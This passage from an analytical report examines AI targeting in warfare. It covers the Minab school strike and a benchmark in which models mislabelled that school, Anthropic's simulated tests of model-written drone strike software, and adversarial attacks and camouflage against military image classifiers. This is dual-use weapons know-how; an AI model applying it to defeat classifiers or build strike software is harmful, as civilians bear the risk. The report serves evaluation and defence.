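The gap between 22 and zero is too large to be due to chance. But the 32 questions were all about one place, so they measure how consistently a model gets that place wrong and can't establish how often it would be wrong about schools in general. Even for Minab, a model with no errors in 32 trials could have a true error rate as high as 9 percent. A model can also avoid marking the school without recognising it, because it declines to mark anything nearby or because it has learned about the strike, which was world news months before the test.

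Vals AI said it had not evaluated targeting accuracy, compliance with the laws of war or performance in real US military work. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real operation. Most of the drone images were artificial, which may have made the models more or less accurate than they would be with real footage. The researchers also had no access to the model versions that the companies tailor for government.

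The study is therefore weak evidence about the error rate of any weapon, but better evidence against assuming that a model with excellent general scores will handle a new and dangerous task well. Claude Opus 5.5 and its rivals were among the most capable models in August and September 2026, yet their rates on the same satellite images ranged from zero to more than two in three.

### The strike on the school in Minab

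On the morning of 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school during lessons. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that outdated information had led them to the wrong target. The Pentagon has not published its full findings, and in November an official declined to comment because the investigation was continuing.

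The school building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) used satellite images to show that by 2016 boundary walls and three separate gates divided the school from the base. Images from 2017 and 2018 show grounds and walls painted like those of other schools in the area. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used that listing to prepare the coordinates without checking it against current images.

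Some people in the system had reason to doubt the listing. A letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned it as early as 2019. Zachary Cohen of CNN reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

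A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the missile had struck its intended point, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The attack was therefore a misidentification, which better guidance could not have prevented. The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. That intelligence and the outdated listing could both have contributed, but it is hard to tell how much each did without the Pentagon's findings.

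Much less is known about AI's role. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US and Israeli forces both used Maven in the campaign, but that does not establish that Maven proposed or ranked the school as a target, or had any other role in this strike. In late March there was still no confirmation that AI had helped plan or carry out the strike, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Investigators were reportedly examining whether AI tools had passed on the outdated listing or failed to flag it, though officials had called an AI error unlikely. Just Security argues that if Maven took in the listing unchecked, the software did not create the mistake but may have made it look more trustworthy.

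The real strike and the Vals test involved the same school but different kinds of error. The models had recent images in which the walls, gates and playground were potentially visible, so a model that marked the school had failed to use the evidence it was given. More capable models could correct that kind of error. Central Command's officers, however, reportedly worked from a record that was years out of date. Even a perfect classifier would have repeated the label "naval base" if it read only this record. It would also have repeated the errors in any other outdated entry on the target list.

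AI could help with stale data if it also received fresh images. A program could compare every listed target with the latest satellite picture and flag mismatches, and a better model would presumably find more of them. But somebody would still have to act on the flags. According to CNN, the database already contained warnings, and commanders overrode them to save time. The commanders were trading accuracy for speed when they chose how long to spend checking the list, and they would still have to make that choice with faster software. The software could make checks so quick that nobody has a reason to skip them, or it could supply new targets faster than anyone can check them.

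### Whether war supplies the data that AI needs

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have argued that AI works best with good data and clear goals, but that in war the data tend to be poor and the goals unclear. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that most of AI's impressive successes have come from companies with plenty of data, many opportunities to train their systems, and stable laws. War is rare and unpredictable, much of what happens in it is obscure, and no common authority enforces the rules. AI's success in business may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform in combat.

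An online shop makes millions of recommendations and learns within days which ones led to a sale. An army gets much less feedback. It may go decades without a major war, and after bombing a building it may never learn who was inside. Without that information it cannot label its images of the building correctly, and a classifier trained on the army's guesses will learn to repeat them.

Setting goals is a separate problem. A shop can tell its software to increase sales, but military goals can change. A commander who wants to destroy a bridge today may need it intact tomorrow for his own advance, and a government may change its mind about which losses are worth risking. Better image recognition doesn't solve this problem, because a classifier can identify the bridge correctly both times without determining whether to attack it. Lindsay writes that machine learning finds patterns without any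 understanding of why they might be meaningful or absurd to people.

Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who in the 1980s resigned from a panel advising the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Parnas pointed out that programmers must make assumptions about the enemy's missiles to write software that aims defensive weapons, and that wrong assumptions were likely to produce "subtle but fatal errors". Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. For example, programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and technicians left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which leaves no time for such repairs.

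This argument is strongest for short, rare wars with unfamiliar weapons. It is weaker for a war that lasts for years, as Ukraine's has, because both sides can collect data and correct their mistakes. Lindsay expects armed forces to use AI mostly in more orderly settings, which fits Heller and Ramos's view that autonomous weapons have the best chance in the air and at sea. Some of his scepticism now looks less convincing. He wrote in 2023 that war "at machine speed" was ten years away and always would be, but three years later Admiral Cooper claimed something like that speed for the campaign against Iran.

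### Broader training and combat data

Engineers can train a system on a wider range of conditions so that fewer are unfamiliar. If they add winter scenes and tractors to the invented tank classifier's training pictures, track marks will no longer separate tanks from everything else. The classifier will then learn to rely less on track marks and more on clues that hold in every season. It might do slightly worse in the original summer test, where track marks were useful, but much better in January. A buyer who looked only at the summer scores would then choose the version that does worse in winter.

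Broader training helps most with conditions that engineers can foresee and photograph. Hodge and colleagues note that some data for safety-critical systems are too expensive or dangerous to collect, and that a model may fail to learn a traffic sign that appears in only a few of its training images. Weapon designers face the same difficulty when they have only a few images of an enemy vehicle.

Simulation can fill some of these gaps. With a three-dimensional scene like the one Vals built, engineers could render one tank from hundreds of angles, then easily add snow, smoke or darkness. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. Its images also differ from real photographs, so moving from the simulation to the battlefield is itself a distribution shift. Engineers still need to test the system on real images to find out how much of the training carries over.

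Video from the front in Ukraine is a serious answer to the objection that combat is too rare for AI to learn from. According to Chatham House, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 of these video streams each month to identify targets and map them. Unlike simulations, the videos show real vehicles under camouflage, in smoke and in every season, filmed by the kinds of drone that would carry the software.

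The videos still need correct labels. A clip may show that a drone hit a vehicle but not whether the people inside were soldiers. Armoured vehicles are easier to label than people, so the videos should improve recognition of tanks sooner than recognition of civilians. The videos also come from one war. A program trained to find Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields may need new training before it can pick out landing craft among fishing boats.

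Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it always left the final decision to strike to a human operator because the risk to civilians was too high. This suggests that access to combat data has not yet convinced these developers that their software can choose targets unaided. Their statements seem to conflict with the claim that ten "Terminator" drones had found and attacked targets alone, though different companies may well follow different practices.

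### Recognising the unfamiliar

A weapon does not have to handle every condition if it can detect when it is outside the conditions it can handle. To build such a system, Hodge and colleagues explain, engineers first define its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they claim it is safe. A monitor then runs alongside the classifier and checks whether each input falls inside that set. If a car designed for Europe encounters a Chinese traffic sign, the monitor should raise an alarm, and the engineers should have decided beforehand what the car will do next.

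The invented tank classifier shows why this is difficult. In its training pictures, barrels and track marks always appeared together, so a monitor that looked for unusual combinations would flag a barrel without tracks, as with the tank on frozen ground seen from the side. From the front, the same tank shows neither clue, like a familiar truck, and the tractor shows both, like a familiar tank. A monitor that used only these two clues would miss both errors, which the classifier makes with 99.3 percent confidence. To catch them, it would need to detect a feature the classifier doesn't use, such as the tractor's large rear wheels.

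Even an imperfect monitor can turn a net loss into a net gain. Suppose 10 of every 100 targets are unfamiliar, the weapon is right about 98 percent of the familiar targets and 25 percent of the unfamiliar ones, and a wrong engagement loses 19 times what a correct one gains (G). Attacking all 100 produces a net loss of 86G. If a monitor holds fire on 80 percent of the unfamiliar targets, and by mistake on 10 percent of the familiar ones, the weapon produces a net gain of about 21G. If the monitor holds fire on only half of the unfamiliar targets, with the same false alarms, the weapon produces a net loss of about 21G. The monitor has to stop attacks on about two-thirds of the unfamiliar targets for the weapon to break even.

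The calculation assumes that holding fire loses only the opportunity to strike. This is roughly true of a drone that hunts tanks, which can fly on and look for another. A gun that defends a ship has no safe fallback, because an unfamiliar object may be a new type of missile, and holding fire could lose the ship. Its designers have to decide whether firing wrongly or holding fire wrongly is worse before they know what the object will be.

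If there is time, the weapon can gather more evidence or hand the case to a person, but both take longer. A machine with a good monitor might be faster and more accurate than people with familiar targets, but no faster than people with unfamiliar ones. The trade-off would then remain in the cases where the machine is least accurate. A monitor for unusual images would also miss some changes in how a building is used, because a former barracks with an unchanged roof still looks familiar. A rule that blocks any target whose record is older than a set limit could have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab, provided that commanders could not switch the rule off.

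### Learning after deployment

Engineers can also retrain a system with images from its first missions. In a long war, the tank classifier might fail in the first snow and work well by the end of winter. (Whether anyone can certify a weapon that keeps changing is a separate problem, and so is an enemy who deliberately creates unfamiliar conditions.) Retraining doesn't prevent the first failures, though, and a war that lasts a few days may end before engineers can retrain the system.

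This kind of learning depends on finding out which attacks were wrong. The United States normally assesses a strike like the one on Minab in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week. Cohen reported that by early July, more than four months after the strike, nobody had ordered the third, a review of all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. One official told him that an independent investigation had taken its place. His other sources said that Central Command had shared that investigation's findings with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

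## Opponents who adapt to the weapon

An opponent can find out what makes a weapon fail and then create those conditions on purpose. Anything an opponent does to make the weapon fail, such as using jamming, camouflage or decoys, is a countermeasure. Snow can also hide the track marks that a tank classifier relies on, but it does so by chance, so it is not a countermeasure.

Average accuracy is a good guide to a weapon's performance only if the opponent cannot choose the conditions. Suppose a weapon identifies 95 percent of targets correctly in nine equally common kinds of condition and 20 percent in a tenth. If p(c) is the accuracy in condition c, and w(c) is how often that condition occurs, then:

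average accuracy = sum of w(c) × p(c) over all conditions

worst-case accuracy = the lowest p(c)

If the condition the weapon meets depends only on the weather, its average accuracy is 87.5 percent. If the opponent can always create the tenth condition, accuracy falls to 20 percent. If the opponent creates it in three engagements out of four and the weather determines the rest, accuracy is about 37 percent. Raising accuracy in the nine good conditions to 99 percent lifts the weather-dependent average to 91 percent, but accuracy in the tenth condition stays at 20 percent.

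The opponent first has to find the weakness. If only one disguise in 100 fools the weapon, an opponent who tries 300 different disguises has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then put it on every vehicle. If only one in 1,000 fooled a better weapon, the opponent would have to try about 3,000 for the same chance. Better AI makes the search slower and more expensive, but an opponent who captures a weapon can run the search in a workshop. Even a very strong system may have such a weakness. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat a Go program far stronger than any human by using an odd strategy that another program had found.

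Camouflage that does not fool a weapon may still slow it down. In the earlier calculation with Wald's test, the better system needed 2.3 seconds to reach an error rate of 1 percent. If camouflage removed three-quarters of the evidence in each look, that system would need nine seconds, as long as the weaker system needs without camouflage. A disguise that makes every look misleading is worse, because it keeps the error rate above a certain level no matter how long the weapon looks.

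### Anthropic's simulated flight tests

In September 2026 Anthropic reported how well AI models could write flight software for a small simulated drone. In the main test, the software had to fly the drone into a vehicle that had already been marked as the target, so the test was mostly about misses, not misidentification. Each model made 60 launches in each of nine settings. These are the shares that hit:

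| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, conspicuous vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Low-contrast vehicle | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

No model consistently solved the settings in which the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. The test designers fixed these settings in advance, so no opponent was adapting to the software. In combat, opponents choose whether to use camouflage, evasion and decoys. Opus 5's overall figure of 20 percent weights all nine settings equally, but a driver who expects drones will try to make every attack resemble the hardest ones.

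The stronger models gained most in the easy settings. Opus 5 beat Sonnet 5 by 75 percentage points against the parked vehicle but by only 8 against the low-contrast one. The 8-point lead represents about five hits, so it is imprecise, but the difference between the easy and hard settings is very large.

Camouflage was less effective in another test, in which the drone had to find a target and drop a weight near it. Against a camouflaged car zigzagging among obstacles, Mythos Preview's software came within five metres on 53 percent of flights and Opus 5's on 44 percent. Wind caused more trouble than camouflage. When an uncamouflaged target weaved in gusts, Opus 5's software succeeded on 28 percent of flights, and no other model's succeeded on more than 7 percent.

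A further test measured navigation. With clean GPS signals, the software from every model except Sonnet 5 typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When GPS cut out, Opus 5's software typically ended 15 to 20 metres away and came within five metres on about a third of flights. False signals were harder to handle than missing ones. All the models did poorly when the GPS position drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest case, which combined sudden jumps with a persistent drift. Software can detect a missing signal and rely on other instruments, but a slow drift gives no obvious sign that the GPS is wrong.

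Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. The simulated scenes were much simpler than real ones, which made the task easier in some ways but also made camouflage easier. Real drones may carry better cameras, including infrared ones, and some have a separate target-tracking module, which would avoid the main cause of failure in the harder settings. The models also worked without the internet or human help. Anthropic therefore regards the results as a minimum and expects a motivated team to do better. That expectation is reasonable, but a motivated opponent would also have time to improve the camouflage.

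### Guided weapons under jamming in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer towards coordinates entered before firing. Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told a committee of the US Congress that the shell's hit rate in Ukraine was 70 percent at first but fell to 6 percent after six weeks, as Russian forces adapted their jamming (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). He credited the example to Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London.

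Ukraine's own figures show a slower decline. Kyiv Post, citing a New York Times account of a classified Ukrainian report, gives a hit rate of 55 percent in January 2023 and 6 percent that August. The report covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts. Over the same months, the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. A Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal also reports that the rate fell from over 50 percent to below 10 percent over several months. It adds that Ukrainian forces fired far fewer shells towards the end and did not observe where many of them landed, so the final rate is uncertain.

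The two accounts agree that the hit rate became very low but differ on whether this took six weeks or seven months. The slower decline is better documented, because the Ukrainian figures cover a known period and number of shells, and Patt's testimony gives neither. Both could be true if the hit rate collapsed quickly in one sector while Russian jamming took months to spread along the front.

Jamming may not explain the whole decline. Kyiv Post points out that gunners may have entered inaccurate coordinates or skipped some of the time-consuming preparation. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and the reason is unclear.

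Other weapons followed a similar course. Ukraine introduced JDAMs, American guidance kits for aircraft bombs, in February 2023. According to the Washington Post investigation, their hit rate dropped within weeks, and some bombs missed by about three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturer delivered a version more resistant to jamming in May, but Russian forces increased their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, the rate was above 60 percent for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs.

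Nearly 90 percent of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets. But the ground-launched version proved ineffective, according to Ukrainian commanders and a military research project cited by The Japan Times (2024). The Pentagon's acquisition chief blamed jamming, along with tactical and logistical problems, for the failure of a weapon that experts believed was the ground-launched version.

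These weapons did not recognise targets, and when they failed, they missed. They are therefore evidence of how quickly an opponent can reduce a guided weapon's accuracy, but not of how often an AI system would choose the wrong target.

### How quickly each side adapts

An adaptation cycle is the time one side needs to respond to a change made by the other. A simple model shows why it matters. In it, a weapon's hit rate starts at 70 percent, falls in a straight line to 6 percent over six weeks as the opponent adapts, and then stays there. Each update by the weapon's user restores the rate to 70 percent and forces the opponent to start adapting again.

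If the user updates the weapon every three weeks, its hit rate falls from 70 to 38 percent before each update, for an average of 54 percent. If the user updates it every 12 weeks, the rate averages 38 percent for the first six weeks and 6 percent for the next six, for an overall average of 22 percent. In general, let H be the starting rate, B the lowest rate, D the time the opponent takes to adapt fully and T the time between updates:

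average = H − (H − B) × T/(2D), if T is no longer than D

average = B + (H − B) × D/(2T), if T is longer than D

The slower Ukrainian figures make frequent updates much less important:

| Time between updates | Fall from 70% to 6% in 6 weeks | Fall from 55% to 6% in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 65% | 54% |
| 3 weeks | 54% | 53% |
| 12 weeks | 22% | 45% |
| 1 year | 10% | 20% |

If the opponent adapts in six weeks, quick updates help far more than a higher starting rate. If better technology raised the starting rate from 70 to 90 percent but the user still updated the weapon every 12 weeks, the average would rise only from 22 to 27 percent. Updating the original weapon every three weeks would raise the average to 54 percent. An army that judged a new weapon by its first week would greatly overestimate its value for the rest of the war.

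The assumption of a full reset is optimistic. The improved JDAMs lost accuracy again within about two months, and an opponent's old jammers may still partly work against a new version. If each update restores only half of the lost accuracy, and updates come every three weeks, the hit rate eventually cycles between 38 percent just after an update and 6 percent just before the next. The average is then 22 percent, no better than with full resets every 12 weeks.

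Patt testified that Ukrainian units with their own programmers, who could change their drones' software quickly, achieved about 50 percent effectiveness, while units that depended on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20 percent. This suggests that quick updates help, but the units with programmers may also have had better pilots or equipment, so faster updates may not account for the whole difference.

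Software can change much faster than hardware. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts military equipment, which governments buy over decades, with the software it carries, which must change within days or hours. Patt warned that the US military can take months or even years to approve new software. With one update a year, the weapon's hit rate would average about 10 percent under the faster decline, however quickly its programmers worked.

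The user also has to notice that the weapon is failing. If an update takes one week to prepare and install, a user who notices the problem after one week can update every two weeks and average 59 percent in the six-week model. A user who takes nine weeks to notice can update only every ten weeks and averages 25 percent. Jamming that sends shells into open fields may be easy to spot, but decoys may hide the failure for longer because the drone's video appears to show successful strikes.

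### Deliberate attacks on image classifiers

An autonomous weapon that uses a camera may avoid GPS jamming, but its opponent can then attack its image recognition. An adversarial example is an image altered to make a program misclassify it, though a person can usually still recognise what it shows.

The invented tank classifier shows how such an attack works. It adds 3 if track marks are visible and subtracts 3 if they aren't, and does the same with 2 for a gun barrel. A tank that shows both scores +5. If the crew covers the barrel, the score falls to +1 and the program still classifies the vehicle as a tank. If the crew sweeps away the tracks instead, the score falls to −1 and the program classifies it as a truck. An opponent who knows the program's numbers would sweep the ground, although a person would probably think of hiding the gun first. A real network responds to thousands of pixels,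 so an attacker can calculate many tiny changes that add up to a wrong answer.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes attacks on a simple classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The classifier was right 73 percent of the time on unaltered pictures, but its accuracy fell to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about it. An attacker who did not know its design or have its training data could build a substitute, alter pictures to fool the substitute, and use the same pictures against the original. This still reduced accuracy to 18 percent, so secrecy gave the classifier little protection.

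Training on altered pictures makes classifiers much harder to fool. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong standard set of attacks, three points above the previous best. The best accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 100 percent. They predicted that larger models and more data would slowly raise accuracy under attack to a limit of about 90 percent. Part of the remaining gap comes from alterations that change a picture so much that people misidentify it too.

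Adding training data without enlarging the model has diminishing returns. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found this with classifiers trained on extra computer-generated pictures, though the lower quality of those pictures may partly explain the result.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested a wider range of systems: 36 vision models, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered the test pictures by changing colours, overlaying geometric patterns, applying artistic styles and adding other distortions. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of pictures a model had classified correctly before the change but got wrong afterwards. It ranged from nearly 50 percent for a small, older network to 10.3 percent for the best, a large model called DINOv2-G.

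The attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with a tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points with a tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually also have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data reduced the success rate by only about half a point, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in size. The quality of the data mattered too. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images as DINOv2-G, but less selectively collected ones, did not quite match it.

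These results support the view that better AI will be harder to fool. But the gain came mostly from larger networks, which need more computation for each image. A drone has a small processor, so its user may have to accept slower recognition to make the weapon harder to fool.

Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained a network on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The retrained network handled new shapes, sizes and rotations of the patterns, but not colours that were missing from the training pictures. If the same were true of military camouflage, an opponent could counter an expensive round of retraining by changing the colour of its paint.

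The experiment compared six people with five of the models. With the strongest patterns, the best models misclassified about 13 percent of the pictures that people identified correctly. People were right more than 93 percent of the time at every level of difficulty, but they had no time limit. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise objects despite distortions that cause models to misclassify them, but it does not show that soldiers could do so in three seconds.

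The study probably understates the danger from a determined opponent, because its distortions did not exploit knowledge of any model's internal workings and no attacker kept adjusting them until they worked. Research on language models has examined contests between attackers and defenders more directly. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), attackers currently gain more from extra computing power than defenders do if the model stays the same size. But larger models benefit more from defensive training, so defenders may eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing.

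### Why these attacks are hard to carry out in the field

A pattern that fools an object detector in digital images may not work on a battlefield. Zhang and colleagues printed patterns designed to confuse three object detectors, attached them to a Jeep, and filmed it from a drone as it drove through desert and dense foliage. The patterns had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but on the real Jeep they stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because its camera could no longer capture the details.

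The patterns might have to be as large as football fields to hide something from an aircraft at long range. The opponent also cannot control the aircraft's viewing angle. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, even if a pattern worked in 99 percent of video frames, the program would identify the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds on average. Software could join these identifications into a track, though this would be harder if they came in clusters, with long gaps whenever the camera was at an unhelpful angle.

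Cheaper attacks often worked better than sophisticated ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that identified speakers by their voices and was right 82 percent of the time. A sophisticated attack lowered its accuracy to 70 percent, adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. An opponent with a limited budget would therefore have little reason to choose the sophisticated attack.

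Software updates also removed some weaknesses. In a simulation, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles reduced a radar-image detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the detector on images that included reflectors raised its score to 56. The reflectors also made the area more conspicuous, which could lead the searching side to send another sensor for a closer look.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied. Their evidence is good for surveillance from a distance, but the conclusion may not hold for a small attack drone, which has to come within the range at which the printed patterns worked. They also left decoys for later research, although decoys may be easier to use than patterns that hide a vehicle.

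Later assessments have supported the main finding but have not established how large the risk is. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Its SABER programme is building a team to attack military AI systems in realistic conditions, and should last about two years according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored how an opponent could combine different attacks. Sofia and colleagues recommended in August 2026 that Europe establish adversarial testing of military AI by 2027.

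An opponent may also bypass the camera and break into the weapon's software. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that this is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model, if the attacker can gain access. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Better image recognition would do little against an opponent who could alter the program.

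Experts disagree about how easily updates can fix the remaining weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues write that protecting a model against a particular attack is often trivial once someone has detected it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that flaws in machine learning often cannot be patched as ordinary software flaws can. Both views can be right, because retraining may defeat one pattern of paint but leave the network open to a slightly different one, as happened with the unseen colours in Zimmerli and colleagues' experiment.

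### Autonomy as an answer to jamming

Onboard autonomy is itself a response to countermeasures, including radio jamming and false GPS signals. False GPS signals have less effect on a drone that can navigate by comparing the ground with a stored map. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that the British Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable to jamming because it used two navigation systems besides GPS, including one that matched the terrain below to an internal map. Russian air defences still shot down some of these missiles.

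Sofia and colleagues write that AI navigation has made drones in Ukraine substantially more effective. A fair comparison for an autonomous drone is therefore sometimes a remotely piloted drone that has lost its link and will probably crash. An autonomous drone that hits a legitimate target on 40 percent of its flights and does no harm on the rest would be a great improvement over that drone.

However, autonomy changes what the opponent has to attack. Jamming usually makes a drone miss, but an opponent can also trick a drone that chooses its own target into misidentifying it. In the earlier break-even example, a weapon that was right in 97 of 100 engagements had a net value of 40G, with a loss of 19G for each wrong one. If jamming turns 20 of the correct engagements into harmless misses, the value falls to 20G, but if deception turns them into attacks on civilian vehicles, it falls to −360G.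 An army that replaces a remotely piloted drone with an autonomous one may have fewer failures but more harmful ones.

Some deceptions only waste ammunition. If the opponent sets out nine convincing decoys for every real vehicle and the drones cannot tell them apart, nine drones in ten will strike decoys. When a decoy costs less than a drone, the opponent gains from each exchange even if the drones fly perfectly. The drones can move closer or look from several directions before attacking, but this takes time and gives the opponent more chances to shoot them down.

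### When adaptation favours the weapon

A weapon is most likely to stay accurate when it recognises its target by something the opponent cannot easily change. A crew can repaint a tank in an afternoon, but a missile that slows down to avoid being recognised gives the ship it is attacking more time to shoot it down. A defensive gun that looks for fast objects on a collision course may therefore remain effective for longer than a drone that searches for vehicles by colour and shape.

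Countermeasures can also do their user more harm than good. A jammer gives away its position by transmitting, and Ukrainian forces have sometimes used drones to destroy known jammers before firing guided rockets. A tank that stays under camouflage nets to avoid drones cannot take part in an attack. So even a weapon with a low hit rate can help its user, because the threat of it keeps enemy vehicles out of the battle.

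Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder, since paint that confuses a camera may have no effect on radar. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors for this reason, but they warn that the sensors can fail together. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have given the wrong answer.

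The length of the war also matters. Patt testified that a new weapon in Ukraine works at peak efficiency for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. In a war that short, a side with a secret weapon might win before its opponent could adapt, but that advantage shrinks if the opponent has already studied the weapon elsewhere. One Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia was sharing what it learned about Western weapons with China.

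In a long war, the weapon's user does best by updating it much faster than the opponent can adapt. Zhang and colleagues recommend standing support teams that can quickly detect and respond to threats to military AI. AI could speed up this work by finding failures in combat video and helping programmers correct them, but an opponent could use the same technology to search for new disguises. If both sides became twice as fast, the average hit rate in the six-week model would stay the same, because it depends on the ratio of update time to adaptation time. The average is 54 percent when the user updates the weapon every three weeks and the opponent needs six weeks to adapt. It falls to 38 percent if the opponent cuts that time to three weeks and the user gets no faster.

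## How much testing can prove

Commanders have to decide whether to switch on a weapon before they see how it performs, so they need to know that it is reliable. Thirty tests would give them little reason to believe that it fails only once in 10,000 engagements, even if that is its true failure rate.

Suppose a new weapon has an 80 percent chance of being right in 99 of 100 engagements and a 20 percent chance of having a hidden fault that makes it right in only 60. If a correct engagement gains G and a wrong one loses 19G, the weapon must be right 95 percent of the time to break even. Without more evidence, the commander should expect it to be right about 91 percent of the time and to lose an average of 0.76G per engagement by using it. Ten trials without a failure would cut the chance of the fault to about 0.2 percent, and the commander could then expect to gain nearly 0.8G per engagement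 from the same weapon.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, call trust based on evidence "justified confidence". They argue that the Pentagon's usual 1-to-9 scale of technology readiness does not provide it for AI. A system can reach level 7 after a prototype works in an operational setting, yet still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

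### What a run of clean trials shows

If a weapon fails in a share p of engagements, and each trial is independent of the others, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To find out how bad the weapon could be after a clean run, testers look for the value of p that would produce such a run only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

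p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A weapon with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of n-trial tests.

The number of trials a commander needs therefore depends on his break-even reliability:

| Loss from a wrong engagement | Break-even reliability | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
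| G | 50% | 5 |
| 19G | 95% | 59 |
| 99G | 99% | 299 |
| 999G | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 9,999G | 99.99% | 29,956 |

Based on the earlier break-even figures, a gun that defends a ship might need only five error-free trials, while the same gun used over a city could need about 3,000.

A weapon usually has to be much better than the required standard to pass. One that fails once in 10,000 engagements has only a 74 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once during those trials, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

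The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers collect 3,000 images on 30 flights, with 100 images from each. If the correlation between errors on the same flight is 0.5, the images provide only as much evidence as about 59 independent trials. A perfect score would then show that the failure rate is below 5 percent, instead of below 0.1 percent as it would with 3,000 independent trials.

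Live firing makes large samples expensive. If a missile costs $1 million, 3,000 shots cost $3 billion in missiles alone. A driverless-car company, by contrast, can collect evidence while its cars earn money. If 5,000 cars each drove 60,000 miles a year, they would cover 300 million miles. A year without a fatal crash would then show a fatal-crash rate below about one per 100 million miles.

Testers can check a weapon's target identification without firing it. They can fly its camera and software over a training area, record what it would have attacked, and repeat the flight the next day. This makes it cheaper to test whether a weapon identifies targets correctly than whether it hits them. But testers still have to arrange realistic targets and civilians, whereas a driverless car meets real traffic on every trip.

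### More conditions than anyone can test

A test programme might vary ten conditions: light, weather, season, ground, viewing angle, distance, type of vehicle, camouflage, nearby traffic and jamming. If each has three levels, such as day, dusk and night for light, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Testing every combination 3,000 times would take about 177 million trials.

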